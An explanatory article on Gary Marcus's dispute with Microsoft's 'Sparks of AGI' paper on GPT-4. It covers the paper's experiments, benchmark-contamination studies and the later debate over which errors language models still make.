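# Gary Marcus's rebuttal of Microsoft's "Sparks of AGI" paper on GPT-4

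## What Microsoft's researchers claimed about GPT-4 in March 2023

In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model (a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text). Later that month, fourteen Microsoft researchers led by the computer scientist Sébastien Bubeck published a 155-page paper, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence: Early experiments with GPT-4* (the Sparks paper). They argued that GPT-4 could count as an early, incomplete form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system with the breadth and flexibility of human intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected the claim a day later, and for years afterwards he cited errors that language models continued to make.

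There is no agreed standard for what counts as AGI, and this is part of the dispute. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* lists several standards. One comes from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who predicted in 1970 that machines would be able to read Shakespeare and grease a car. A later one, the "coffee test", requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. GPT-4 would fail both because it has no body.

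This American Life's *Greetings, People Of Earth* explained next-word prediction to a radio audience. In training, the network receives a line of text with the last word missing, predicts that word, and adjusts its internal numbers according to whether the prediction was right. In use, it takes the user's request, calculates a likely next word, adds that word to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Programmers don't supply rules for tasks such as solving puzzles or writing recipes, so the model acquires all its abilities while learning to predict words.

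Bubeck taught at Princeton before spending a decade at Microsoft Research, according to the Computer History Museum's profile *Sébastien Bubeck*. He now leads mathematics research at OpenAI, as Loupia reported in *OpenAI accusé d'avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme* (2026). In 2022 Microsoft was OpenAI's main partner and was preparing to add the new model to its search engine, Bing, so a small number of its researchers could use GPT-4 months before the public. They worked with early GPT-4, an unreleased, text-only version that OpenAI had not yet trained to avoid hate speech and misinformation. Some of them started as sceptics, including Ronen Eldan, a mathematician in the group, who told This American Life that he had thought such models were skilled bluffers and changed his mind only after long mathematical conversations with GPT-4.

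By then Marcus had spent more than a decade criticising deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that was used to build GPT-4. In 2012 he wrote of the work of Geoffrey Hinton, one of the method's pioneers, that "a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon". The Decoder cited the line in its report on the Sparks paper. In *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, Marcus called himself "at least modestly bullish on AGI" and doubted only that large language models would lead to it.

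### The claim and its qualifications

The central claim of "Sparks of AGI" was that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as" an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. In a passage that Sharick (2023) quoted in *Paper Review*, the paper added that this did not mean GPT-4 was perfect at what it did, came close to doing everything a human can do, or had motives and goals of its own.

"Sparks of AGI" used a definition of intelligence that a group of psychologists had published in 1994. The definition describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes the ability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, grasp complex ideas, and learn quickly and from experience. The researchers chose tests to cover these abilities roughly one by one, such as mathematics and programming for reasoning and abstraction, and games for planning and learning. They used "AGI"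 to mean a system with broad abilities of this kind at or above the human level.

GPT-4 does not meet that definition if it is read strictly. "Sparks of AGI" says that learning from experience is arguably missing from the model, because its weights stay fixed after training and it can learn only within a session. The paper also expresses doubt about how far the model can plan. Its claim therefore depends heavily on the words "early" and "incomplete". In a talk at MIT that Newport described, Bubeck said that anyone who cares about solving problems, abstract thought, complex ideas and reasoning about new material has "to call GPT-4 intelligent". He left out planning and learning, the two abilities in the 1994 definition where the model did worst.

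In a 2023 interview on Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* podcast, he accepted his host's distinction between "agi" in lower case and "AGI" in capitals. He said GPT-4 had the first, since it could discuss and reason about any topic and use tools. He said it lacked the second because it remembered nothing from one session to the next and users could not easily teach it new concepts.

The title sounded bolder than these qualifications. Bubeck and Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, were unsure how to describe what they had seen, according to a New York Times article that Khaleej Times reprinted. They settled on "Sparks of AGI" because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination.

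### How the team tested the model

Machine learning researchers usually measure progress with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. Bubeck gave Microsoft Research two reasons for using other methods. The first was contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, which makes recall look like reasoning. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data, so it might have included any public test. Google's BIG-bench, a large suite of tasks, contained a hidden code meant to reveal such exposure, and GPT-4 could reproduce it. The second was that existing benchmarks had become too easy.

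Tests designed for people had a different weakness. GPT-4 outscored every human user of one website's mock interview for programming jobs at Amazon, but Bubeck thought it misleading to conclude that Amazon could hire it. Such an interview doesn't test whether candidates will remember today's work tomorrow, because people are assumed to be able to.

The team reported some conventional scores. Sharick listed results on two collections of programming problems, HumanEval and LeetCode, along with about 80% on the multiple-choice part of the US medical licensing exam and over 70% on a bar exam. But the argument rested mainly on tasks the researchers invented, which they thought the model could not have encountered before. They read the answers and judged whether these showed understanding. For example, they asked for a letter in which Mahatma Gandhi recommends an electron for US president. They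 also had the model explore a text-based game and then help a person find a leak in a kitchen.

This method avoids the problem of contaminated benchmarks, but the people who choose the tasks also decide what counts as success. In a passage that Velez reproduced in *An Overview of Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, the researchers called their approach "somewhat subjective and informal" and acknowledged that it might not meet the standards of scientific evaluation. They defended it as a necessary first step towards more formal tests. Outsiders could not repeat the experiments on early GPT-4, which became one of Marcus's objections.

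### A unicorn, nine eggs and a rhyming proof

The best-known experiment began when Bubeck was awake at night, wondering whether a model that had learned only from text could draw. He asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing figures in mathematical documents. A TikZ drawing is a list of commands that place shapes at given coordinates, so the model had to describe the animal as geometry without seeing the result. When Bubeck ran the code, it produced a crude but recognisable unicorn with an oval body, rectangular legs, a mane, an oval head and a small yellow triangle for the horn.

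Ece Kamar, a co-author, suspected that the model had memorised a unicorn from somewhere. To test this, the researchers deleted the commands for the horn and turned the animal to face the other way. They then gave the altered code to a fresh session of GPT-4 and told it that the code drew a unicorn with its horn missing. The model added a horn in the right place on the head. A memorised copy of the original drawing would not have been enough, because the head's coordinates had changed and the model had to work out the new position from the code. Bubeck concluded more broadly that GPT-4 had the concept of a unicorn. The test supports this conclusion but does not prove it. It shows that the model could relate a verbal description to a set of coordinates, and people disagree about how much more a concept requires.

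The second task was to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. Wollowski (2024) quoted the answers in detail in a set of lecture slides, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. ChatGPT, the older OpenAI system used for comparison, put the bottle at the bottom, balanced the nail on it, and set the eggs on the nail, with the laptop and the book on top. GPT-4 placed the book flat on a table, arranged the eggs on it in a three-by-three square, laid the closed laptop across them, stood the bottle on the laptop, and put the nail on the bottle cap, point upwards.

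Bubeck called this "absolutely the right answer". The order is sensible, and the square of eggs spreads the load in a way the question does not hint at. The explanation is weaker. GPT-4 said the nail's sharp tip would keep it from rolling off the bottle, but the flat head underneath is what keeps it in place. The answer also includes nothing to stop the eggs from rolling. A correct arrangement with a wrong reason is hard to score, and the team had no marking scheme for it.

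For the third task, the researchers asked for a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, with every line in rhyme. The standard proof goes back to Euclid. If the primes formed a finite list, multiplying them all together and adding 1 would give a number that no prime on the list divides, since each leaves a remainder of 1. But every whole number above 1 has at least one prime divisor, so the list must be missing a prime. GPT-4 put an argument for this into verse. Khaleej Times reported that Bubeck told an audience at MIT his reaction had been "What is going on?"

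Of the three examples, this one provides the least evidence of mathematical reasoning. Euclid's proof appears in countless textbooks, and GPT-4's training data surely included it many times. The model's contribution was to make each line rhyme while keeping the argument valid. "Sparks of AGI" treats this ability to combine material from distant fields as a key sign of intelligence.

### The limits that the authors reported

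The same paper lists many failures. GPT-4 hallucinated, presenting false statements as fact. When asked where to find the McDonald's at Seattle's airport, for example, it gave gate C2 instead of B3. Bubeck believed that one kind of hallucination could soon be solved completely. If a summary contains something absent from the original text, a second copy of GPT-4 can find the error by comparing the two. He had no solution for questions about the world at large, where there is no original text to check against.

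"Sparks of AGI" described GPT-4's patterns of intelligence as "decidedly not human-like". The model could solve hard high-school competition problems in mathematics but also made mistakes in elementary arithmetic, and when a researcher pointed out an error, the conversation often became less coherent. The paper placed its mathematical ability well below expert level and noted that it could not prove new theorems, the achievement Bubeck regarded as the clearest test. GPT-4 also wrote valid tunes with hardly any harmony, and when it had access to a search engine, it looked up even the capital of France.

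### Why the authors blamed next-word prediction

One sum shows the weakness that interested them most. The researchers asked for the value of 116 × 114 + 178 × 157. Someone with pencil and paper would write:

- 116 × 114 = 13,224
- 178 × 157 = 27,946
- 13,224 + 27,946 = 41,170

A model that answers at once has to write 41,170 from left to right, starting with the 4 and the 1. But the 1 depends on a carry from the hundreds column (224 + 946 = 1,170), so the model has to calculate both products and add their later digits before it writes anything. It can do only a limited amount of calculation before each piece of text, and it can store intermediate results only in the text itself. Once it has written "13,224", it can use that number to predict the rest, which makes the remaining work easier.

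The accuracies fit this explanation. When the prompt told GPT-4 to write down every intermediate step before the answer, *Sparks of AGI* reports 100% accuracy for sums of this form with numbers from 1 to 40, and 90% for numbers from 1 to 200. Without that instruction, GPT-4 failed even on simpler sums, according to Velez. However, *Goat* (2023), a paper on a language model specialised in arithmetic, reports that step-by-step prompting improved GPT-4's multiplication and division of large numbers only marginally. Writing out the steps helps when the model can do each one reliably, but long multiplication has many steps, and GPT-4 misaligned digits, miscopied numbers and got partial products wrong.

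The remedy did not work on other tasks because they required GPT-4 to look ahead. The team showed it the equation 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 and asked it to change one number on the left so that the total became 106. The only solution is to change the 4 to a 6, which adds two more sevens, or 14. A person would find this by trying each number in turn and looking ahead to the result. GPT-4 confidently gave a wrong answer. In another test, it had to write a poem whose last line reversed the words of the first. It began with "I heard his voice across the crowd" without considering the last line, which then had to be "Crowd the across voice his heard I".

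"Sparks of AGI" distinguished incremental tasks, where each added word or sentence brings the solution nearer, from discontinuous tasks, which need an idea that reorganises the whole. Next-word prediction suits incremental tasks. On discontinuous ones, a model that only writes forward cannot plan an ending or take back a bad start. Bubeck noticed that GPT-4 then made matters worse by justifying its mistakes, because they had become part of the text it was continuing.

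For this reason, "Sparks of AGI" raised the possibility that AGI would need a new paradigm beyond next-word prediction. It discussed extensions such as outside tools, a built-in long-term memory, and a slower process of deliberation to oversee the fast production of words. Bubeck blamed the way the model generated text more than the way it learned. He suspected that predicting enormously varied text had forced the network to develop general principles. In a smaller experiment he cited as support, a network trained on equations with three unknowns could solve only those, while one trained on the same equations plus Wikipedia could also handle four or five. On that view, next-word prediction might be a good way to create intelligence but a poor way to use it. He called it an open problem whether the errors of fact and reasoning could be fixed or were a fatal flaw in large language models.

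## Marcus's objections in 2023 and the replies to them

Marcus had made much of his case before the Sparks paper appeared. When OpenAI released GPT-4, he wrote a post, *GPT-4's successes, and GPT-4's failures*, in which he called the model both amazing and a failure. It did very well on university and law school admission tests, and the teaching site Khan Academy had already adopted it. But he considered it only quantitatively better than earlier models. It still had the problems with truthfulness and reliability that he had described a year earlier in his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. People could not rely on it to guide robots or scientific discovery, the uses that had made AGI exciting to him. He sided with Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who regarded such models as an "off-ramp" from the road to AGI.

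Marcus also criticized OpenAI for disclosing nothing about GPT-4's size, architecture or training data. He argued that without those details, nobody could explain the model's successes or predict its failures. OpenAI's technical report gave competition and safety as the reasons for withholding them. The company said it planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

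Marcus's reply to the Microsoft team, "The Sparks of AGI? Or the End of Science?", was mainly about secrecy. He briefly repeated that hallucination, reliability and complex planning remained unsolved, and noted that the team had admitted the trouble with planning. He left out his usual point-by-point criticism because he thought secrecy was a deeper fault in the paper.

### The calculator comparison

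Marcus called the paper's central claim silly because it was "entirely open to interpretation". He suggested that under the same wording, a calculator might count as an early, incomplete AGI, as might Apple's voice assistant Siri or Eliza, a 1960s chatbot that turned users' sentences back into questions.

The comparison of GPT-4 with a calculator and Eliza fails as a comparison of abilities, because the Microsoft team based its claim on breadth, and GPT-4 is far broader than either. A calculator can only do calculations. Eliza would respond to any sentence but could not solve problems. The same GPT-4 model wrote programs, answered medical questions and put a proof into rhyme.

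Marcus had a point, though, because a ranking does not set a threshold. "Sparks of AGI" never specified how broad a system had to be, or how good at each task, to count as an early AGI. It also named no result that would have shown GPT-4 was not one, and it treated the model's failures at planning as part of what made it "incomplete".

Later in 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale with six levels of generality: "No AI", Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman (Intermittent Conjecture, 2023). They rated ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI" and judged that nobody had yet built a "Competent" one. A scale like this gives "early AGI" a definite place, but only one level above "No AI".

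### Why outsiders could not test the claim

Marcus's more serious objection was that the scientific community could not test the claim at all, because it had no access to the training data and so could not check for contamination.

Marcus also objected that OpenAI had begun to add users' experiments to its training data, a problem pointed out to him by Ernest Davis, a New York University computer scientist who often writes with him. A puzzle that a researcher invented to test one model could therefore help train the next. Marcus wrote that this was destroying scientists' ability to test how well models generalise to new cases, which he considered the most critical question.

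Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, later measured how far researchers had exposed their tests in this way. OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on conversations in the ChatGPT web interface, but not on data sent through its API, which other software uses to call the model. Researchers had used the web interface in 90 of 212 papers that tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, exposing a total of about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks.

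The route Davis described was therefore real, and researchers had used it heavily. But the study measured exposure, not its effect, because outsiders did not know how much of this material OpenAI trained on. Researchers could also protect new tests by using the API, so Marcus exaggerated when he implied the damage was unavoidable.

The New York Times article that Khaleej Times reprinted reported another obstacle. Outside experts could not run early GPT-4, and Microsoft said the public version was less powerful. If an outsider got a worse answer from the public version, OpenAI's extra training before release might explain it, and a good answer would support the paper only indirectly. Microsoft and OpenAI would have had to give outsiders access to the early version as well as publish the training data.

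### Publicity and the demand for openness

Marcus called the *Sparks* paper a press release "masquerading as science". Coca-Cola may keep its formula secret, he wrote, but it can't expect scientific credit for a formula nobody has seen. Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the New York Times that big companies were "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches". He noted that *Sparks* acknowledges its approach is subjective and informal. In Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, found some of the phenomena interesting but the claims "over-the-top", and warned that talk of highly intelligent systems leads users to trust them even when they are deeply flawed.

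Microsoft had a motive, as it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. That is a reason to check the paper's claims, but it does not show that they are false. The charge also fits the paper's title better than its contents. "Sparks of AGI" reports many failures, and advertisements rarely include an admission like the one Sap quoted.

Marcus then turned from secrecy to policy. He wrote that if Coca-Cola released a self-improving formula that might end democracy or give people fatal medical advice, the public would want hearings. Microsoft and OpenAI, he argued, were releasing powerful, unreliable systems on a huge scale, and only the two companies could address the risks because they shut scientists out. He demanded transparency and wrote that without it "we must contemplate shutting these projects down".

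This argument doesn't depend on whether GPT-4 was an early AGI, because a system that makes mistakes can do harm when millions of people rely on it. One commenter on the post agreed with Marcus about transparency and safety, but thought GPT-4 did show sparks of AGI, since ordinary people make mistakes too. The commenter was not yet ready to support a shutdown.

### Bubeck's answer to contamination

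Bubeck accepted the premise about data, which was one reason his team had invented its own tasks. In his interview with Microsoft Research, he said the way to test intelligence was to ask creative, difficult questions whose answers are not online. He pointed out that search engines can answer hard questions too, and nobody calls them intelligent. GPT-4 impressed him because it could also explain and discuss its answers.

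His method still supports the modest claim that the model can do more than retrieve a stored answer, since even one success on a really new task would show this. The researchers need good reason to think the task is absent from the training data, but they don't need to see all of that data. The unicorn with the missing horn is a fair example, because they had altered the code themselves. To that extent, Marcus was wrong that secrecy made the claim untestable.

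The method does not show how often the model succeeds, especially when the researchers choose which answers to publish. It also depends on their judgement of what is new. Bubeck was "pretty sure" that nobody had put a TikZ unicorn online, but he could not search OpenAI's data either. A newly worded question can also have a familiar structure.

The Microsoft team tried to ensure that GPT-4 had not seen its programming test problems in training by using 100 LeetCode problems posted after 8 October 2022, later than the model's main training data. GPT-4 matched or beat human users. Sceptical readers replied that LeetCode collects questions that companies have already asked in job interviews, so a recently posted problem may be old.

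### Evidence from programming contests

Codeforces, a programming contest site, offers a stricter test because its problems are original. GPT-4's training data mostly ended in September 2021, so researchers could compare its results on problems from before and after that date. In March 2023 the programmer Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones.

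The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then examined the cutoff more closely in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems published before 5 September 2021, but none published after 12 September. When they gave it only a problem's title, it produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared, although it had no internet access.

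OpenAI's own Codeforces score was poor and came from recent problems, so this leak did not inflate it. However, Narayanan and Kapoor considered OpenAI's safeguards weak for the professional exams it advertised. The company took three random 50-character pieces of each question and searched for exact matches in the training data. This check would have missed a copy with different names and numbers.

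A larger study supported the suspicion that GPT-4 had memorised solutions. In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 6,738 Codeforces problems from before its training cutoff and 1,378 from after it. They also counted how often each problem's name appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If GPT-4 was recalling solutions, it should have done better on problems that appeared often on GitHub, but only if they were old enough to be in its training data.

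The results matched that prediction. Before the cutoff, each step up on a logarithmic scale of GitHub mentions raised the odds of passing a test by 4.5%. After the cutoff, the number of mentions made no difference. On Project Euler, a collection of hard mathematical programming puzzles, each step raised the odds by 47.8% before the cutoff. GPT-4 solved none of the roughly 70 newer puzzles.

Memory was probably not the whole explanation. Roberts and colleagues found that, among problems published after its training cutoff, GPT-4 still did better on the easier ones, as a programmer of limited ability would, so it seems to have had some ability to solve problems it had not seen. These studies support Marcus's distrust of public benchmarks, but they don't cover the tasks that the Microsoft team invented.

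### New problems, altered puzzles and the trouble with grading

Other critics used Bubeck's method and reached the opposite conclusion. In *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023), Konstantine Arkoudas, who worked at the company Dyania Health, tested the model on 21 simple reasoning problems. He wrote most of them from scratch and altered the rest so that GPT-4 would be less likely to recognise them. He read the model's explanations and often asked follow-up questions. By his count, it solved none of the problems.

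In one failure, GPT-4 multiplied 1,405 by 1,421 and got 1,996,025 instead of 1,996,505. In another, Arkoudas told it that a woman had a measurable heart rate at 9 a.m. and blood pressure at 7 p.m., and died at 11 p.m. When he asked whether she was alive at noon, GPT-4 answered that it was impossible to say definitively. Arkoudas argued that these were not the kind of slips a tired person makes and then corrects, and concluded that GPT-4 was "utterly incapable of reasoning".

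That conclusion is stronger than his evidence. Arkoudas found the errors robust, but he acknowledged that GPT-4 could answer the same question differently at another time, and he reported individual conversations without success rates. A Hacker News user, owenversteeg, tried six of the problems and got correct answers to five, including the one about the dead woman. The answer to the sixth, a logic puzzle about cards, was wrong again. This informal trial settles little, partly because OpenAI kept changing the model behind ChatGPT. But the failures Arkoudas reported have much the same weakness as the successes the Microsoft team reported, because both come from selected conversations judged by the people who presented them.

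In August 2023, Davis and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson used a larger set of 105 original problems in science and mathematics. They gave GPT-4 two tools, the Wolfram Alpha calculation service and a program for running code. Davis (2024), in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, tested a newer OpenAI model on the same set a year later and found significant improvement, though spatial reasoning remained a frequent obstacle. New tests were still possible, despite his earlier worry. But the first trial had been public for a year by the time of the second, which makes contamination harder to rule out.

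Changing a familiar puzzle is a quicker check. The Sparks paper included the riddle of a traveller who must ferry a fox, a chicken and some corn across a river without leaving the chicken alone with either of the others. A social-media user, twitskeptic, replaced the fox with a cow. The usual first move, taking the chicken across, now leaves the cow free to eat the corn, and GPT-4 left them together. One trial can't establish a failure rate, but GPT-4 appears to have applied a memorised solution to the wrong puzzle.

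Researchers still use such changes to prevent memorisation. *GIM* (2026), a test of language models, has a river puzzle in which the raft has a weight limit and a dove provides lift. Four leading models averaged 0.796 on it, with partial credit for incomplete answers.

Even a written proof can be hard to mark. Readers discussing the Sparks paper online disagreed about one that the authors had labelled correct. At one step, GPT-4 had two numbers x and y for which g(x) + g(y) ≤ 2xy, and it had assumed that g(x) > x². It concluded that g(y) < y², because otherwise g(x) + g(y) would be greater than 2xy. It did not show why. One reader called the step nonsense and the proof wrong, and others then supplied the missing argument:

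- If g(y) ≥ y², then g(x) + g(y) > x² + y².
- Since (x − y)² ≥ 0, x² + y² ≥ 2xy.
- So g(x) + g(y) > 2xy, which contradicts the starting condition.

The critic withdrew the word "incorrect" in favor of "incomplete", but added that if a person had written the proof, one might still wonder whether they understood the step or skipped it because they couldn't do it. To address this, the critic suggested giving a model two versions of each problem, one true and one slightly altered to make it false, and asking for either a proof or a counterexample.

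### The exchange of October 2023

In October 2023 the computer scientists Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, its former director of research, made a bolder claim than the Microsoft team had. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an essay in the magazine Noema, they argued that ChatGPT and its rivals had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They compared these models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by modern standards but was still the first general-purpose electronic computer, because people could program it for many kinds of task.

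On their account, a narrow system performs tasks that its engineers chose in advance, while a general one can take on a task the engineers never envisioned once a user describes it. This distinction answers the calculator comparison better than the Sparks paper did, because a user can't get a calculator to do a new kind of task by describing it.

They also replied to Marcus's view that robust AI needs machinery for manipulating symbols, as people do in logic or algebra. If he meant that a system needs it to count as AGI, they thought he was judging how the system was built instead of its abilities. If he was predicting that systems without it would fail, a good enough test could prove him wrong. But they shared his distrust of exam scores, since developers often tune models to the kinds of questions in an exam.

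Marcus and Davis, in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), called the essay "an epic act of goal-post shifting". They denied that models performed competently at nearly every language task people can do, citing multiplication and the rules of chess among their counterexamples. They also argued that nobody can know which parts of AGI matter most before someone builds it. They added that graphics chips and the World Wide Web have many uses their inventors never planned, yet neither is an AGI.

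The point about unknown parts is a good objection to the essay's wording. The chips and the web are weaker examples, because people do the thinking when they find new uses for them, while a language model carries out the new task itself. But the ENIAC analogy has a gap too, because computer scientists can check a machine against a mathematical definition of a general-purpose computer, and they have no such definition of general intelligence.

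Marcus had proposed a definition of AGI in 2022, when he offered Elon Musk a bet on when it would arrive. His definition required intelligence that is "flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". In 2023 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested that AGI meant doing better than a typical person at virtually all the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Marcus replied that this lowered the standard by leaving out reliability. He pointed out that people are bad at long multiplication, but nobody would want a calculator that was merely better than the average person. He said an AGI should do what people ask, but recognize when it can't do something and decline.

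This argument is in tension with Marcus's definition, which asks for reliability comparable to a human's, because a calculator is far more reliable than any human. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought that removing every flaw, including the ones humans also have, would amount to building a superintelligence. Marcus's case is stronger when he demands that a system recognize its limits. A sensible person who can't multiply two large numbers mentally will use paper, but GPT-4 gave Arkoudas a wrong product with no sign of doubt.

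Reliability also affects how broad a system's abilities appear to be. The list of tasks GPT-4 could do in 2023 was very long if an occasional success counted, but much shorter if users had to be able to depend on the result.

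## The errors Marcus kept citing and what later models did with them

Marcus was collecting the mistakes of OpenAI's models long before GPT-4. In January 2020 he published a set of prompts that GPT-2 had completed absurdly. When GPT-3 came out later that year, he co-wrote an article containing a new set. The blogger Scott Alexander reprinted nine prompts from the first set and six from the second in *My Bet*, a 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten. People later described them as 15 problems that GPT-3 couldn't solve, although nine of them were failures of GPT-2.

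In one prompt, two trophies are on a table, another is added, and the total is left blank. GPT-2 filled in five. In another, someone with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell it, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." Marcus thought the wording had made grape juice sound like a poison. In a third, a dining table is too wide for a doorway. GPT-3 suggested cutting the door in half with a table saw, when the obvious solution is to turn the table on its side or take off its legs.

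Alexander gave the same prompts to a newer version of GPT-3. By his marking, it got between five and seven of the first nine right, and four and a half of the other six. He predicted that newer, larger models would keep correcting the errors Marcus found in their predecessors, each within a year or two. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, a user tried all 15 prompts and judged every answer correct.

Memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the improvement, but those answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the prompts had been online for years and may have been in GPT-4's training data. Marcus advised against testing models with well-known examples word for word. However, the published articles mostly contained the wrong answers, so a model that only copied them would have repeated the mistakes. Alexander had also tried a similar problem alongside each original, and the GPT-4 user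 reworded a couple and got equally good results.

In a reply quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Marcus agreed that the chance of a correct answer on any given example had gone up between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but he saw no reason to think that the underlying problem had gone away. Alexander's results counted against the claim that a given error would persist, but Marcus was claiming that errors of the same kind would keep appearing. Alexander recognised the distinction, writing that someone could fix any particular fault in Eliza and the chatbot would still have nothing like human intelligence.

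### Multiplication and family relations

In their October 2023 reply to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, Marcus and Davis listed kinds of error instead of single prompts. They wrote that models at the time couldn't count, multiply five-digit numbers, reliably generalise kinship relations, reliably follow the rules of chess, or obey an instruction not to make things up. Testing claims like these requires success rates over many examples.

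Marcus gave such rates for multiplication later that month in *Math is hard*. Someone had sent him a paper as proof that language models can multiply. The paper's model, MathGLM, had been trained on 50 million arithmetic examples and got 85.16% of five-digit multiplications right. ChatGPT got 5.43% right, and a model that Marcus called only "GPT" got 6.64%. His own example was 47,323 × 19,223, which equals 909,690,029, and he counted close answers as wrong. MathGLM's accuracy also fell as the numbers got longer. Marcus concluded that it relied on similarity to its training examples and had never learned the procedure a calculator follows.

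The scores show that all these models were unreliable, but the conclusion about procedures goes further than the evidence. A person who knows long multiplication also makes more mistakes with longer numbers. The results also depended on the prompt. In *ChatGPT (4) can do 3-digit multiplication* (2023), a blogger named Bob taught GPT-4 with worked examples, as he might teach a person. It learned to multiply three-digit numbers but not four-digit ones, and he pointed out that the four-digit failure showed only that his prompt had failed.

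A model can avoid the problem by passing the calculation to a program. This didn't work well at first. In 2023, Marcus and Davis reported mixed results in mathematics and physics in *Getting GPT to work with external tools is harder than you think*. But in June 2025, Lawrence Chan wrote in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet easily produced software for 13-digit arithmetic.

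The kinship example came from *The Reversal Curse*, a September 2023 paper by Lukas Berglund, Owain Evans and colleagues. They asked GPT-4 to name a celebrity's parent, and it was right 79% of the time. When they gave it the parent and asked for the child, it was right only 33% of the time. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The researchers also trained older models on invented facts, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", and the models then couldn't name the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*.

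Marcus called this a clear failure of reasoning and traced it to a weakness he had described in his 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*. But the models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so they could make the inference. They failed to retrieve the fact from the other direction. Next-word prediction probably explains this, since a sentence that names Cruise first trains the model to produce "Pfeiffer" after "Cruise", but not "Cruise" after "Pfeiffer". A comment under the researchers' post, *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, reported that later studies had found a much smaller effect in models that also trained on reversed text.

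### Vowels, states and the free version of ChatGPT

In February 2025 Marcus tested the free version of ChatGPT and reported the results in *ChatGPT in Shambles*. He asked for a table of US states with their income and population, and ChatGPT left out more than half of the states. After he complained, it produced a longer list without Alaska. He then asked for the number of vowels in the name of each Canadian province. ChatGPT gave British Columbia nine instead of six, and it counted the "h" in "Northwest Territories" as a vowel. Counting letters is hard for a language model because it receives text in chunks called tokens, which are often whole words. Marcus asked how AGI could be imminent if a chatbot couldn't make simple tables.

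Benjamin Todd (2025), in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, objected that Marcus had used the wrong model. The free version of ChatGPT ran GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. Todd paid $20 a month for o1, a reasoning model. Reasoning models are language models trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out long intermediate work before they answer. o1 listed all 50 states and added population density without any of the errors Marcus had found. Todd then asked it to count the vowels in the states' names, and that seemed to work too. He still expected the data to contain some mistakes, as a human assistant's work would.

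Todd later commented that he had felt unsure about the post after publishing it, and that he and Marcus had smoothed things over a bit on Twitter. Todd's objection was still sound. Marcus had said openly that he was using the free version, and his test was a fair check of a product many people used. But he drew a conclusion about how close AGI was, which required testing the best models available.

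Newer models still made this kind of mistake. On the day OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a user asked it how many US states have an "R" in their names, and it got the answer wrong. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Is Still a Bullshit Machine* followed up and found that GPT-5 struggled with the question. These are anecdotes, like Marcus's and Todd's, and they don't give an error rate.

### Making things up

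Marcus's favourite example of a hallucination was a chatbot's false claim, in a biography of him that a reader sent him in 2023, that he owned a pet chicken named Henrietta. In *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, published in May 2025, he described a newer case. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, had called the American actor Harry Shearer British, connected him with the film *Jaws*, and misnamed his character in *This Is Spinal Tap*. Marcus noted that a quick look at Wikipedia would have corrected most of this.

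He also cited a study that gave models 60 questions and the CNN articles containing the answers. Depending on the model, they hallucinated between 15% and 60% of the time. He added that OpenAI's o3 hallucinated more than some of its predecessors. Specialist legal research tools also made errors despite having access to documents. A reader of Marcus's February post quoted a Stanford study in which two of these tools gave incorrect information more than 17% of the time and a third hallucinated more than 34% of the time.

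In his May 2025 post about Shearer, Marcus also repeated his complaint that models couldn't reliably follow the rules of chess despite having millions of games in their training data. He gave no rate for illegal moves in either 2023 or 2025.

| Kind of error | Model alone | With tools or other help |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | GPT-4o miscounted vowels, and o1 apparently didn't (February 2025); GPT-5 miscounted states with an "R" (August 2025) | A short program can count exactly |
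| Five-digit multiplication | ChatGPT 5.43%, "GPT" 6.64%, MathGLM 85.16% correct (2023) | Exact if the model writes and runs a correct program |
| Kinship | GPT-4 79% correct from child to parent, 33% from parent to child (2023) | Models succeed when the prompt contains the fact |
| Rules of chess | Unreliable according to Marcus in 2023 and 2025; he gave no rate | A chess program can reject illegal moves |
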